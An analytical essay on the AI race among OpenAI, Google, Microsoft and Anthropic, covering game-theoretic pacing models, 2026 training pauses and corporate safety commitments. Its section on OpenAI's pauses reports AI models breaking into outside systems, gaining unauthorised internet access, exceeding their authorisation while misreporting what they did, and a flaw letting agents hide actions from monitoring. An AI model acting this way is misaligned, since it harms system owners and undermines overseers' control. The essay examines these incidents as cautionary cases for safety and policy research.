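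In December, three years after Google declared a "code red", Altman declared one at OpenAI because Gemini had surpassed ChatGPT on important tests. He moved people from planned products to improving the chatbot. UnHerd warned that panic at the leading company could pull the whole industry into a race for speed, as the launch of Sputnik had pulled in Washington.

From what is publicly known, OpenAI's code red was not as bad as Google's earlier one. Google moved safety staff to product work and sped up its ethical reviews. OpenAI reportedly took staff from other products, and a company can improve its product quickly without testing it less. There is direct evidence that the alarm led to lower standards only in Google's case.

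The reversal counts against explanations based on the companies' characters. If OpenAI were simply reckless and Google careful, they should not have changed places so easily. Each took more risks when it felt it was losing its position, as the race models in earlier sections predict for developers whose lead becomes small. That does not excuse either company, because a company can resist a temptation that affects everyone, as Anthropic did for several months in 2022.

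### Did OpenAI start it?

Someone who blames OpenAI can point out that Google had kept back LaMDA and Sparrow and changed its rules only after ChatGPT appeared. Sarah Myers West, who directs the AI Now Institute, called the contest between companies a race to the bottom and feared that products were appearing before anyone fully understood their behaviour. OpenAI was a cause of the rush in the winter of 2022, even if Google would have released a chatbot by the summer anyway.

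The danger of an arms race was foreseeable when OpenAI released ChatGPT. People at another company in the same city, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, did foresee one and delayed a product because of it. This weakens the defence that OpenAI did not know what it was starting. If ChatGPT's success was an accident, as Quartz believes, OpenAI should get less blame, but blame depends on what a person could have expected, not only on what they intended. Altman had also considered how rivals would react to releases, and seems to have got the answer wrong. That is a mistake in judgement rather than malice, but he still had reason to think about the matter.

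Another defence is that the race had already begun and ChatGPT only made it visible. According to a Barrington Hills Observer (2023) article on the founders of the main AI companies, their quarrels over safety led them to set up separate laboratories, and each split sped up the competition. Altman's email and the rumour about Claude fit this account well. They make it hard to call OpenAI the sole aggressor, because it believed that others were about to act.

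However, companies can race to build a technology without racing to release it. Before November 2022, several companies were building chatbots, and Google and Anthropic had each decided to delay releasing theirs, but four months later no company was still holding back. The earlier competition explains why OpenAI hurried, but not why Google lowered its standards that winter rather than the previous summer, when it had the same rivals and a working chatbot.

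The decisive choices may have come after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI was then a small company with an unusual product. That product led to a contest among the largest companies in the world only because Microsoft provided money and distribution and Google decided to respond in kind. ChatGPT gave Google a reason to improve its search engine, but it did not force Google to approve products more quickly or force Microsoft to do anything.

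These explanations can all be partly true, and internal documents would show how much weight each deserves. The most useful would be Google's launch plans from before 30 November 2022. If Google already planned to release a public chatbot in early 2023 under its old review rules, ChatGPT affected the care Google took more than the timing. If it had no such plan, OpenAI's release had a much larger effect. If Microsoft planned to put a chatbot in Bing whether or not OpenAI released one first, Microsoft bears more of the responsibility. OpenAI's internal forecasts would show whether its leaders expected rivals to follow. Lawsuits may yet make some of these documents public, as they did with Altman's email.

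On present evidence, OpenAI bears the most responsibility for starting the race to release chatbots, since it moved first and others had seen why it might be wise to wait. Microsoft comes next, because it widened the race when it had the least need to. Google's release of a chatbot was an understandable response, but the Green Lane was not necessary.

### Was the harm serious?

In 2022 and 2023, chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft invented facts, insulted some users and gave others biased answers. Hao says that some of ChatGPT's 100 million users used it abusively. These harms were real but mostly small, none amounted to a disaster, and companies corrected several of them within days or weeks. Many people also found the products useful. If the companies were accused only of releasing faulty chatbots a few months early, the charge would be minor.

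The releases had one benefit for safety. Hao recalls that policymakers were barely thinking about OpenAI before ChatGPT, and within a year they were writing rules for the whole industry. The public started using the technology while it was still too weak to do great damage. If every company had kept its models private for another two years, people might have started with a much more capable system and no experience of the technology's faults.

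However, that benefit came from one company making one model public. It did not require Google to speed up its reviews or Microsoft to release a search engine that it had to restrict almost immediately.

A more serious charge is that the episode sped up the arrival of stronger models. If Anthropic was right that developers needed time to learn how to build these systems safely, this left them less of it. Pichai's estimate suggests that Google's first chatbot came only a few months early. The investment probably mattered more than the date, because sums like Microsoft's $10 billion pay for larger models as well as earlier ones. But some of that money also pays for safety research, and another company's success might have attracted the same investors a year later. Nobody has measured the net effect, so the charge is plausible but unproven.

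The companies also learned to treat a rival's release as a reason to shorten their own checks. This was a small fault in 2023, when the worst likely result was an embarrassing chatbot conversation, but it was more serious by 2025, when OpenAI reportedly spent only days testing models far more capable than the one behind ChatGPT. OpenAI is directly to blame for any testing it cut that year, because it decided how long its testers would get. Google and Microsoft share some of the blame for making such cuts normal.

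## Can the leader slow the race alone, and must it try?

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their training in 2026 without waiting for rivals to do the same. The effect of such a pause depends on how rivals respond. The developers in the 2013 race model choose once and never react, so the model cannot show this effect. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, analyses a race in which two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time.

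### A race in which firms can stop

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its total progress so far. Safety, which covers alignment research and society's readiness for AI, advances at a steady rate g that is slower than racing. If g is 0.5, a year of safety work makes up for six months of racing.

Both firms face a hazard only when the frontier is ahead of safety. The hazard is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. It may grow as the frontier pulls further ahead, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. A pause doesn't remove the hazard at once, because existing models are still ahead of safety. If the frontier is ahead by six months of racing and g is 0.5, the firms must pause for a year for safety to catch up.

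Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the frontier matters, so a follower adds no hazard by catching up unless it goes on to pass the leader. The follower is more dangerous in the earlier models. In the 2013 model, it makes the leader careless as it gets closer, and in the model by Stafford and colleagues, it may deploy a risky system of its own. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption suits a follower that repeats what the leader has already done and takes the same precautions, but it poorly describes one that copies the leader's capabilities without its safeguards.

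Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races, while the leader advances until it is a chosen distance ahead of safety, then stops until either safety or its rival catches up. When the firms are level with each other and with safety, both advance at safety's rate. If they are level but somewhat ahead of safety, both pause. The leader is therefore willing to lose its lead, but it races if its rival overtakes it.

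### When waiting pays

An example with invented figures shows when firms would prefer to keep to safety's pace. Suppose firms discount future profits by about 10 per cent a year, and g is 0.5. The profits of two level firms grow by 5 per cent a year if both race and by 2.5 per cent if both keep to safety's pace. The hazard is the same at any distance above safety. A firm's value is its current yearly profit divided by a single rate, which is the discount rate plus the hazard, minus the growth rate.

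If both firms pace, there is no hazard, and each is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.025), or 13.3 times its yearly profit. If both race, each is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.05 + hazard) times its yearly profit, which is 16.7 times when the hazard is 0.01 a year and 11.1 times when it is 0.04. Racing and pacing give the same value when the hazard is 0.025 a year.

Ten years of racing at a hazard of 0.025 a year carries a 22 per cent chance of disaster. Firms that care only about profit would be indifferent between that gamble and complete safety. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms ignore the harm a disaster does to everyone else, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted some of that loss. A company's reluctance to slow down is therefore not evidence that the danger is small.

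The comparison shows which outcome the firms prefer, but not whether either is an equilibrium. At a hazard of 0.04 both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless of what it does may still do best by racing. Which outcomes are equilibria depends on how much a firm's progress helps it and hurts its rival. Suppose a year of racing raises a firm's profits by about 10 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 5 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem then gives three regions.

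| Hazard of racing, per year | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.025 | Yes | No |
| 0.025 to 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 0.05 | No | Yes |

When the hazard is below one cutoff, a firm does better by abandoning any joint slowdown and racing, so firms can't sustain a permanent one. Above a higher cutoff, even a leader whose rival never slows down gains by temporarily advancing no faster than safety work does. Between the two cutoffs, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

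The middle region is wider when rivals hurt each other more. Suppose competition is much fiercer, so that a year of racing nearly triples a firm's own profits and cuts its rival's by 63 per cent. The values of 13.3 and 11.1 stay the same, because the gains and losses almost cancel when both firms advance together. But racing is now an equilibrium up to a hazard of 0.525, or a 41 per cent chance of disaster within a year. Fierce competition can keep two firms racing at a level of danger that both would give up a lot to avoid.

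### What a leader risks by going first

This example again uses a hazard of 0.04, with a leader that is level with safety and six months ahead of its rival. If the leader slows to safety's pace while the follower keeps racing, the follower catches up after a year. From then on, either both keep to safety's pace or both race. The table gives the leader's value at the start, as a multiple of its yearly profit.

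| What happens | Mild competition | Fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| The leader races on | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| The leader slows, and the rival joins it on drawing level | 13.0 | 8.3 |
| The leader slows, but the rival never does | 11.0 | 7.0 |

Under mild competition, the leader loses about 1 per cent if its attempt to slow the race fails and gains 17 per cent if it succeeds, so it should try if it sees more than about a 5 per cent chance that its rival will join in. In Fudenberg and Koh's own example, the leader loses a similar amount if a slowdown fails. It earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down until its rival catches up, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start.

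Under fierce competition, a leader that slows down loses 37 per cent if its rival races on and 26 per cent even if the rival cooperates, because the lead is so valuable. Such a leader would let its rival catch up only if its lead was less than about two months. A long lead gives a company more time to wait but also more to lose by waiting, so it does not always make restraint easier, contrary to the usual assumption. If AI resembles the fierce case, it might be in Anthropic's interest to let OpenAI catch up, but not in the American companies' interest to let China do so.

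Firms can also start slowing down too late. In the same example, two level firms prefer to wait for safety only if the wait is shorter than about three years and two months. If it is longer, the lost growth and the continuing hazard outweigh the benefit of reaching safety, so both race on. Two firms that left the safety threshold together would pass this point after a little over three years of racing. A leader that says it will slow down once the danger is plain may no longer have a reason to do so by then.

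Once both firms are pacing, the threat that both will race forever after any breach can keep them pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that in the middle region this threat is credible and works whenever joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. But cooperation between firms is not always safe for the public. When a firm's own progress is profitable enough, two firms can do better than pacing by taking turns at risky development, and the public would still bear the danger of each turn.

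### Models that rivals cannot see

A threat to retaliate is useful only if the firm making it notices the breach. In another version of the model, each firm deploys a new capability after a fixed lag, and the capability stays hidden until then. A firm that breaks a slowdown can therefore race for the whole lag and build a lead before its rival responds.

At a moderate hazard, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. At a lower hazard it fails whatever the lag, and at a higher one it can last with any lag. With a hazard of 0.04, the longest lag at which pacing can last is about 11 years under mild competition but four and a half months under fierce competition. Secrecy is therefore most harmful where a lead is most valuable. In the 2013 model, information can make a race more dangerous, but that result doesn't apply here because developers in that model could not respond to what they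 learned by pacing together.

AI companies keep stronger models than they release, so a rival cannot tell from public rankings whether a company that claims to be slowing down has done so. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing internal progress, for instance by admitting outside evaluators such as the research organisation METR. When Amodei proposed this in September, Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. A leader can take this step alone, and it is a much smaller sacrifice than losing a lead. But it could show rivals how close they are or which methods work, so evaluators would need to report a company's pace without giving away its research.

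### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training after a series of incidents in which AI models under test got into outside computer systems without permission. On 18 August it described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also cited early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the level of cyber capability that its safety rules class as "Critical".

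OpenAI's pause was partial, as smaller training runs and evaluations continued (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety. It began to release Astra on 3 September, within about two weeks of the announcement.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again later that month, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October (ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). In late September the company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*,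 2026).

The pauses did lead to repairs. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them move between machines and reach the internet. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

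OpenAI also reported that its models' behaviour had improved. According to its *GPT-6 Astra*, in a test based on the summer's main incident, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test, and did so after the incident. It also held back Astra's first successor for overstepping its authority, so Astra's perfect score on one test evidently did not mean the problem was solved.

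The permanent safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the work it monitors. A two-week stop takes up less than 4 per cent of a year, but the monitoring uses extra computing for as long as the work continues. Rivals that monitor less can use that computing to improve capability, so a common rule would help most with this kind of restraint.

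### What rivals did meanwhile

No other developer agreed to stop while OpenAI's training was paused. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) wrote in August that Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back, but that there was no formal agreement to slow down. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, during OpenAI's second pause, and the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, after that pause had ended. OpenAI began rolling out a new ChatGPT interface the same day, and Google announced a workplace assistant the next day. IBTimes Australia commented that this activity did not look like a pause.

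The comment is fair if a pause means selling nothing new. But by Fudenberg and Koh's measure, a cheaper model or a better interface adds hazard only if it advances the frontier. Such products still matter because they bring in customers and money for the next stage of the race. The flagship models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released in November matter more. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated its new model Critical for cybersecurity and High for both AI self-improvement and biological and chemical capabilities. Frontier models were still gaining dangerous capabilities after the pauses, and nobody can say whether safety had narrowed the gap.

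Some companies near the front have been willing to let others lead, and Siegler notes that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have both said so publicly. But both companies have large investments in OpenAI and Anthropic and still have teams trying to build frontier models. Their remarks show that a company can accept not being first when it owns part of the leader, but few competitors own such a stake.

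OpenAI's pauses cannot have set it back very much. Astra topped Epoch AI's index after the summer pause, and OpenAI stayed second on the Artificial Analysis index from October to November. Google came much closer to OpenAI over those weeks, but it had a new flagship model and might have come just as close if OpenAI had never paused.

These results are weak evidence about the effects of a longer stop. A gap in training mostly affects later models, and OpenAI may have done much of the work on Astra before its summer pause. An opinion piece in the Financial Express argues that a company could lose its technological lead if it spent another six months testing a model while rivals continued at full speed. The events of 2026 don't disprove this, because OpenAI's two training pauses together lasted less than four weeks. But the pauses weaken any claim that a leading company would lose its lead after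 even a short delay.

### Is a pause after an accident restraint?

A company whose models have broken into other people's systems has its own reasons to stop, such as avoiding lawsuits, angry customers and another break-in. OpenAI would probably have paused even if it didn't care about the danger of the race, so its pauses are weak evidence that it would slow down for the sake of others. It also restarted once it had made its repairs, regardless of what its rivals did.

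By the same test, OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence. OpenAI gave up a release during a close contest, and Bloomberg puts the wait for its replacement at nearly two months. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and business customers would have complained about it. OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to shelve the model, so it is hard to tell which motivated the decision.

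Anthropic's delay in November is the clearest case of a leader slowing down by choice. The company ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index when it postponed pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November until at least January. UA.News quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident caused the delay. He said the company would wait longer if it had not made enough progress on security by January. This is close to the leader's rule in the pacing profile, where the firm in front waits for safety.

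Anthropic also used the time to speed up safety work, which Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out because g is fixed. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Moving people does more than waiting because it both slows capability work and speeds up safety work. In the invented example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower the hazard at which pacing becomes possible from 0.025 to 0.02.

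There are reasons to discount this delay too. Smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic had just released a flagship model, so customers would not notice a gap for months. It had also raised $81.3 billion by selling shares on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei's announcement, and could easily afford a six-week delay. If safety advances half as fast as capability, it would gain only as much in a complete six-week pause as capability gains in three weeks of racing.

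Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. Within hours of Amodei's statement, Altman and Brockman published their own, proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI should become. As far as is publicly known, no rival had postponed a training run in return by early December, but Anthropic's pause had not ended either, so it was too early to say the attempt had failed.

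### Does being in front create a duty?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leading firm can lower the hazard directly. If the follower pauses and the leader doesn't, the frontier advances as before. The leader can also pause until its rival draws level, without falling behind. If responsibility grows with power, as Young and Miller both hold in different ways, the leader has a duty that a distant follower doesn't have.

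A leader has limited power to slow the race alone when its lead is short. If every American company stopped and Chinese developers continued at full speed, China would catch up in about six and a half months, based on 80,000 Hours' estimate of the American lead. If safety advances half as fast as AI does during a race (g = 0.5), the gap between them would shrink in that time by only about three months' worth of racing. If the American companies instead slowed to safety's pace, their lead would last thirteen months, but the gap between AI and safety would not shrink. Neither course would be enough if AI is already far ahead of what people can control, because a Chinese developer could push the frontier further after catching up.

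This calculation assumes that followers could keep up the same speed with no one ahead of them, which is doubtful if Chinese developers depend on American companies as heavily as ChinaTalk estimates. A pause by all American companies might therefore also slow the Chinese developers, and the lead would last longer than calculated. A pause by a single company would slow them much less, because they could keep learning from other American companies' models.

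A duty on the leading company alone would be easy to avoid, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can each find a ranking in which another company is ahead, and the order may change within weeks. It makes more sense to place the duty on every company close to the frontier. In the pacing profile, too, both firms slow down when they are level.

The leader's duty to try also depends on how much it would sacrifice. In the example with mild competition, the leader risks 1 per cent of its value for the chance to escape a race that may kill people, and refusing would be hard to defend. Under fierce competition it risks 37 per cent, and its duty is weaker if we follow Barry and Macdonald, who hold people liable for harm they could have avoided without great sacrifice. But a large loss of profit does not always excuse a company that is imposing a serious risk on the public. For example, we would not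 let a factory poison a river because cleaner production would cost it a third of its value.

Another objection is that a slowdown would suit the leaders. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports critics' fear that a slowdown among the largest companies could entrench them just as many others are trying to catch up. Siegler mentions related suspicions that the companies wanted to control their spending before selling shares or had run out of computing power. These worries are reasonable when the leaders negotiate a freeze that also binds their pursuers. They have much less force against a leader that slows down alone, because this gives its pursuers a chance to catch up, so a company accused of building a cartel could answer the charge by slowing down first.

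The leader has a duty to make a serious attempt to slow the race, but it need not stay paused once rivals overtake it. After that, its pause no longer lowers the hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and it loses most of its power to persuade anyone else. As well as pausing, the company should tell its rivals what it will do if they join in, let outsiders check that it has slowed down, and begin while it is still ahead. Anthropic has done part of this by announcing its delay and making the length depend on safety. It could do more by offering to extend the delay if OpenAI and Google postpone their own next runs.

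Such an offer would change the runner-up's situation. While the runner-up is behind, catching up adds no hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and it can say that the leader sets the pace. Once it draws level with a leader that has waited, that is no longer true. If it then races past, it moves the frontier itself and can no longer blame the former leader for its speed.

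## Do developers' own accounts of the race excuse them or bind them?

In July 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, three researchers at OpenAI explained how competition could make AI companies careless and suggested what the companies could do about it in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). The people they thanked for comments included Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Helen Toner, who later sat on OpenAI's board. So some of the people who later led or oversaw companies in the race already knew the argument.

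### Why companies that want to be careful may not be

Companies normally face three outside pressures to make their products safe: customers avoid dangerous products, injured people sue, and regulators punish carelessness. Askell and colleagues argue that all three are weak for AI. Customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never used it, and a disaster could cost more than any company or insurer could pay. Drug companies also gain by being first, but strong outside pressure stops them from skimping on safety. Without that pressure, a company that cuts its safety work gets ahead and its rivals cut theirs to catch up, which leaves them all in roughly the same order as before but with more dangerous products.

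The race is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each expects to gain by not cooperating. Askell and colleagues count a company as cooperating if it keeps its safety work at an acceptable level, even if it competes on everything else.

Whether cooperating pays depends on p, the probability that the rival will cooperate too. Let a be the value of taking care when both do, b of taking care alone, c of hurrying alone and d of hurrying when both do. A company should take care if

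p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

In the invented race between A and B, these values were 50, 0, 60 and 10. Taking care is worth 50p to A and hurrying is worth 50p + 10, so A should hurry however much it trusts B. Trust can change A's choice only if hurrying alone is worth less than taking care together. If c, the value of hurrying alone, were 40 instead of 60, A should take care whenever it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

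Askell and colleagues list five conditions that favour cooperation. One is trust, and the other four lower how much trust a company needs. Each of the following changes to the version in which c is 40 has the same effect.

| Condition | Change in the payoffs | Trust that A needs in B |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 50% |
| Shared upside | Taking care together is worth 60, not 50 | 33% |
| Low exposure | Taking care alone is worth 5, not 0 | 33% |
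| Low advantage | Hurrying alone is worth 30, not 40 | 33% |
| Shared downside | Hurrying together is worth 5, not 10 | 33% |

On these figures, reducing a careful company's loss by 5 when its rival does not cooperate helps as much as increasing the rewards of cooperation by 10.

The formula also exposes an ambiguity in what companies now say about themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls their position a prisoner's dilemma. But in a true prisoner's dilemma, played once, a company would hurry even if it fully trusted its rival to slow down. Companies that would slow down if they were sure of one another are in the second version, where the obstacle is a lack of trust. Rivals that meet repeatedly may be in it too, because each can punish the other later. A company in that position can help build trust, so it cannot cite its rivals'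 unreliability as a fixed fact while doing little to make itself reliable. However, a company that would secretly race ahead if its rivals slowed down has a strong incentive to deny it.

### What OpenAI did with the advice

Askell and colleagues proposed that companies correct false beliefs about how far their interests conflict, work together on shared research problems, open their development to outside scrutiny, and support rewards for safe conduct or penalties for unsafe conduct.

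OpenAI was already trying a form of openness in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages and shared it with a few research partners. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the fear behind that caution misplaced but says it taught OpenAI to release systems gradually. More recently, the company has promised access to outside evaluators, and Altman has said publicly that slowing down is in everyone's interest.

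OpenAI's most direct use of the advice came on 30 November 2026, when Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) summarises the proposal, under which developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would concern whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested measuring capability with perplexity (how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text) and other tests. This seems similar to Askell and colleagues' recommendation that companies agree on benchmarks.

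OpenAI also published its own models' progress on the measure. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. A rival that distrusts OpenAI would therefore learn little from them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step.

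The company has done least about penalties. Its November proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Askell and colleagues had already compared two industries' attempts at self-regulation. The American nuclear industry's inspection body is generally thought more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real sanctions. If that is the reason, shared standards without such a regulator would probably be less successful, like the chemical programme.

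The release of ChatGPT went against the advice. Askell and colleagues wanted companies to build trust by showing one another what they intended. If The Atlantic's report is right, OpenAI instead hurried to launch because of a rumour about Anthropic. Nothing in the public record suggests that OpenAI asked Anthropic about its plans or proposed that both wait.

### Entering to stop somebody else from winning

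In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, organised through some kind of non-profit so that the technology would belong to the world. OpenAI opened that December. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which criticises OpenAI's later move towards profit, reproduces Altman's message.

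Anthropic's founders reasoned similarly when they left OpenAI and set up their own company in 2021. They thought that if powerful AI was coming anyway, it was better to have developers at the frontier who put safety first. Both companies thus began as followers and justified themselves by pointing to a leader, which was Google for OpenAI and OpenAI for Anthropic.

Amodei relied on the same premise in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. By the end of the year he had called on the industry to slow down and delayed his own company's next training run. He can defend the change because he also thinks democracies can slow down by as much as their lead allows. Still, his earlier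 prediction that nobody could slow down substantially fits poorly with his later proposals to do so.

Even if a technology "is going to happen anyway", people may still affect when it arrives and how carefully it is built. Inevitability was enough to justify the founders' concern about AI, but to justify building it they also needed to show that their presence would make the outcome safer. Anyone who distrusts the current leader can give the same reason for entering the race, and extra competitors can raise the risk. The reason therefore works better as a promise than as an excuse, because a company that enters on the grounds that the leader is too careless has committed itself to being more careful.

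OpenAI did badly by this standard in 2022. It had been founded to forestall Google, and it released a chatbot while Google was holding back a working one of its own. Google responded by shortening its safety reviews, so OpenAI's entry made the leader it feared less careful, at least for a time.

Anthropic's record is better but disputed. It held back Claude in 2022 and delayed a training run in 2026 while it was ahead. Jacob Coxon, a former employee, charged that both Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. His judgement alone cannot establish that the two are equally careless, and he may have seen only part of what either did. But he could compare them from the inside, and his charge challenges Anthropic's reason for existing, which is that it differs from OpenAI. Both companies could also be gambling even if Anthropic is much more careful.

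### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI made its best-known promise about rivals in its 2018 charter. It worried that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race without time for precautions. It therefore promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we ...", it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

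In the 2013 race model, withdrawing like this is close to the most useful thing a runner-up can do, because it lets a closely pursued leader take more care. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause in early 2023 as one of the ways the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

However, the clause was a weak restraint. It applies only if somebody else will reach AGI first, and a close runner-up can always say that it might win. A distant follower could not say that, but its withdrawal would do much less good. The charter also names no outside judge of whether a rival is value-aligned. Not For Private Gain quotes Altman's prediction that AGI would probably arrive during Trump's present term, which ends in January 2029. If he still believed that at the end of 2026, when Anthropic was narrowly in front, the two-year trigger was close for the industry as a whole. OpenAI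 could nevertheless deny that the clause applied without contradicting its wording. The charter also says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", which gave its staff a reason to keep competing until the last moment.

In April 2026 Altman published new principles that omit the promise. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman instead expects periods when the company will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a forecast, and he doesn't specify what would trigger such a period, so nobody could say when OpenAI had failed to collaborate as described. He also promises to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but he doesn't explain why he left this one out. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear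 whether the company considers itself released from the promise.

Another clause works in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out what the company must do when a model becomes capable enough to cause severe harm, such as killing or badly injuring thousands of people. The framework lets OpenAI change its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a system with such capabilities "without instituting comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first be able to "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its requirements only on three conditions:

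- it judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions are stricter than critics of such clauses might expect. The requirement to announce any change lets outsiders object, and two companies that both followed the clause could not keep undercutting each other, since neither could go below the other. The clause is weaker when one company has no such rule. Suppose safeguards are scored out of 100, OpenAI's are at 90, and a careless rival releases a model with safeguards at 60. The last condition would allow OpenAI to go down to 61. If every other developer had the same clause, they could all drop to just above the level of the most careless company.

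Only the condition about overall risk prevents this, and its effect depends on the type of danger. If terrorists can already use a rival's model to help make a weapon, a second model that gives the same help may add little risk. But each new model that might escape its makers' control adds its own chance of disaster. If two models each have an independent 5 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 10 per cent. OpenAI's clause covers both kinds of danger, but the excuse that the harm is already available applies only to the first. Even there, it resembles claiming that a second release made no difference because the first was enough, which is a poor defence when two companies act together.

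The framework also contains a rule that does not depend on rivals. For capabilities at its "Critical" level, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The rule became relevant in August 2026, when early evidence emerged about Astra's cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was by then rewriting the framework. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it would update the document before any model reached that level, so the rewriting was not itself a breach. But rivals can't be sure what a company's limits are if it revises them as it reaches them.

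Anthropic had also promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy, dropped that pledge and made its restraint depend more on what competitors were doing. The November delay shows that it could still choose to wait, but rivals no longer have a rule they can rely on to know when it will.

Of these commitments, only the charter's clause, which OpenAI left out of its 2026 principles, requires a company to hold back because a rival is behaving well. The Preparedness Framework permits less care because a rival is behaving badly. In the trust calculation, a promise to match a rival's restraint would raise p for both sides. Permission to respond to carelessness mainly limits a company's loss when others let it down. That limit has some value, since low exposure also helps cooperation, but it gives the careless rival no reason to improve.

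### Asking to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei, Clark and Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic co-founder, signed it. The letter had more than 1,200 signatures within a day and later reached 1,324, the figure Willison gives.

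According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the letter's signatories asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible if one ever became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. The blogger thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, adds that most of them want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents do. They fear a sudden and enormous acceleration once AI automates its own development. The letter is therefore compatible with continuing to race for now, which helps explain why so many senior people could sign it.

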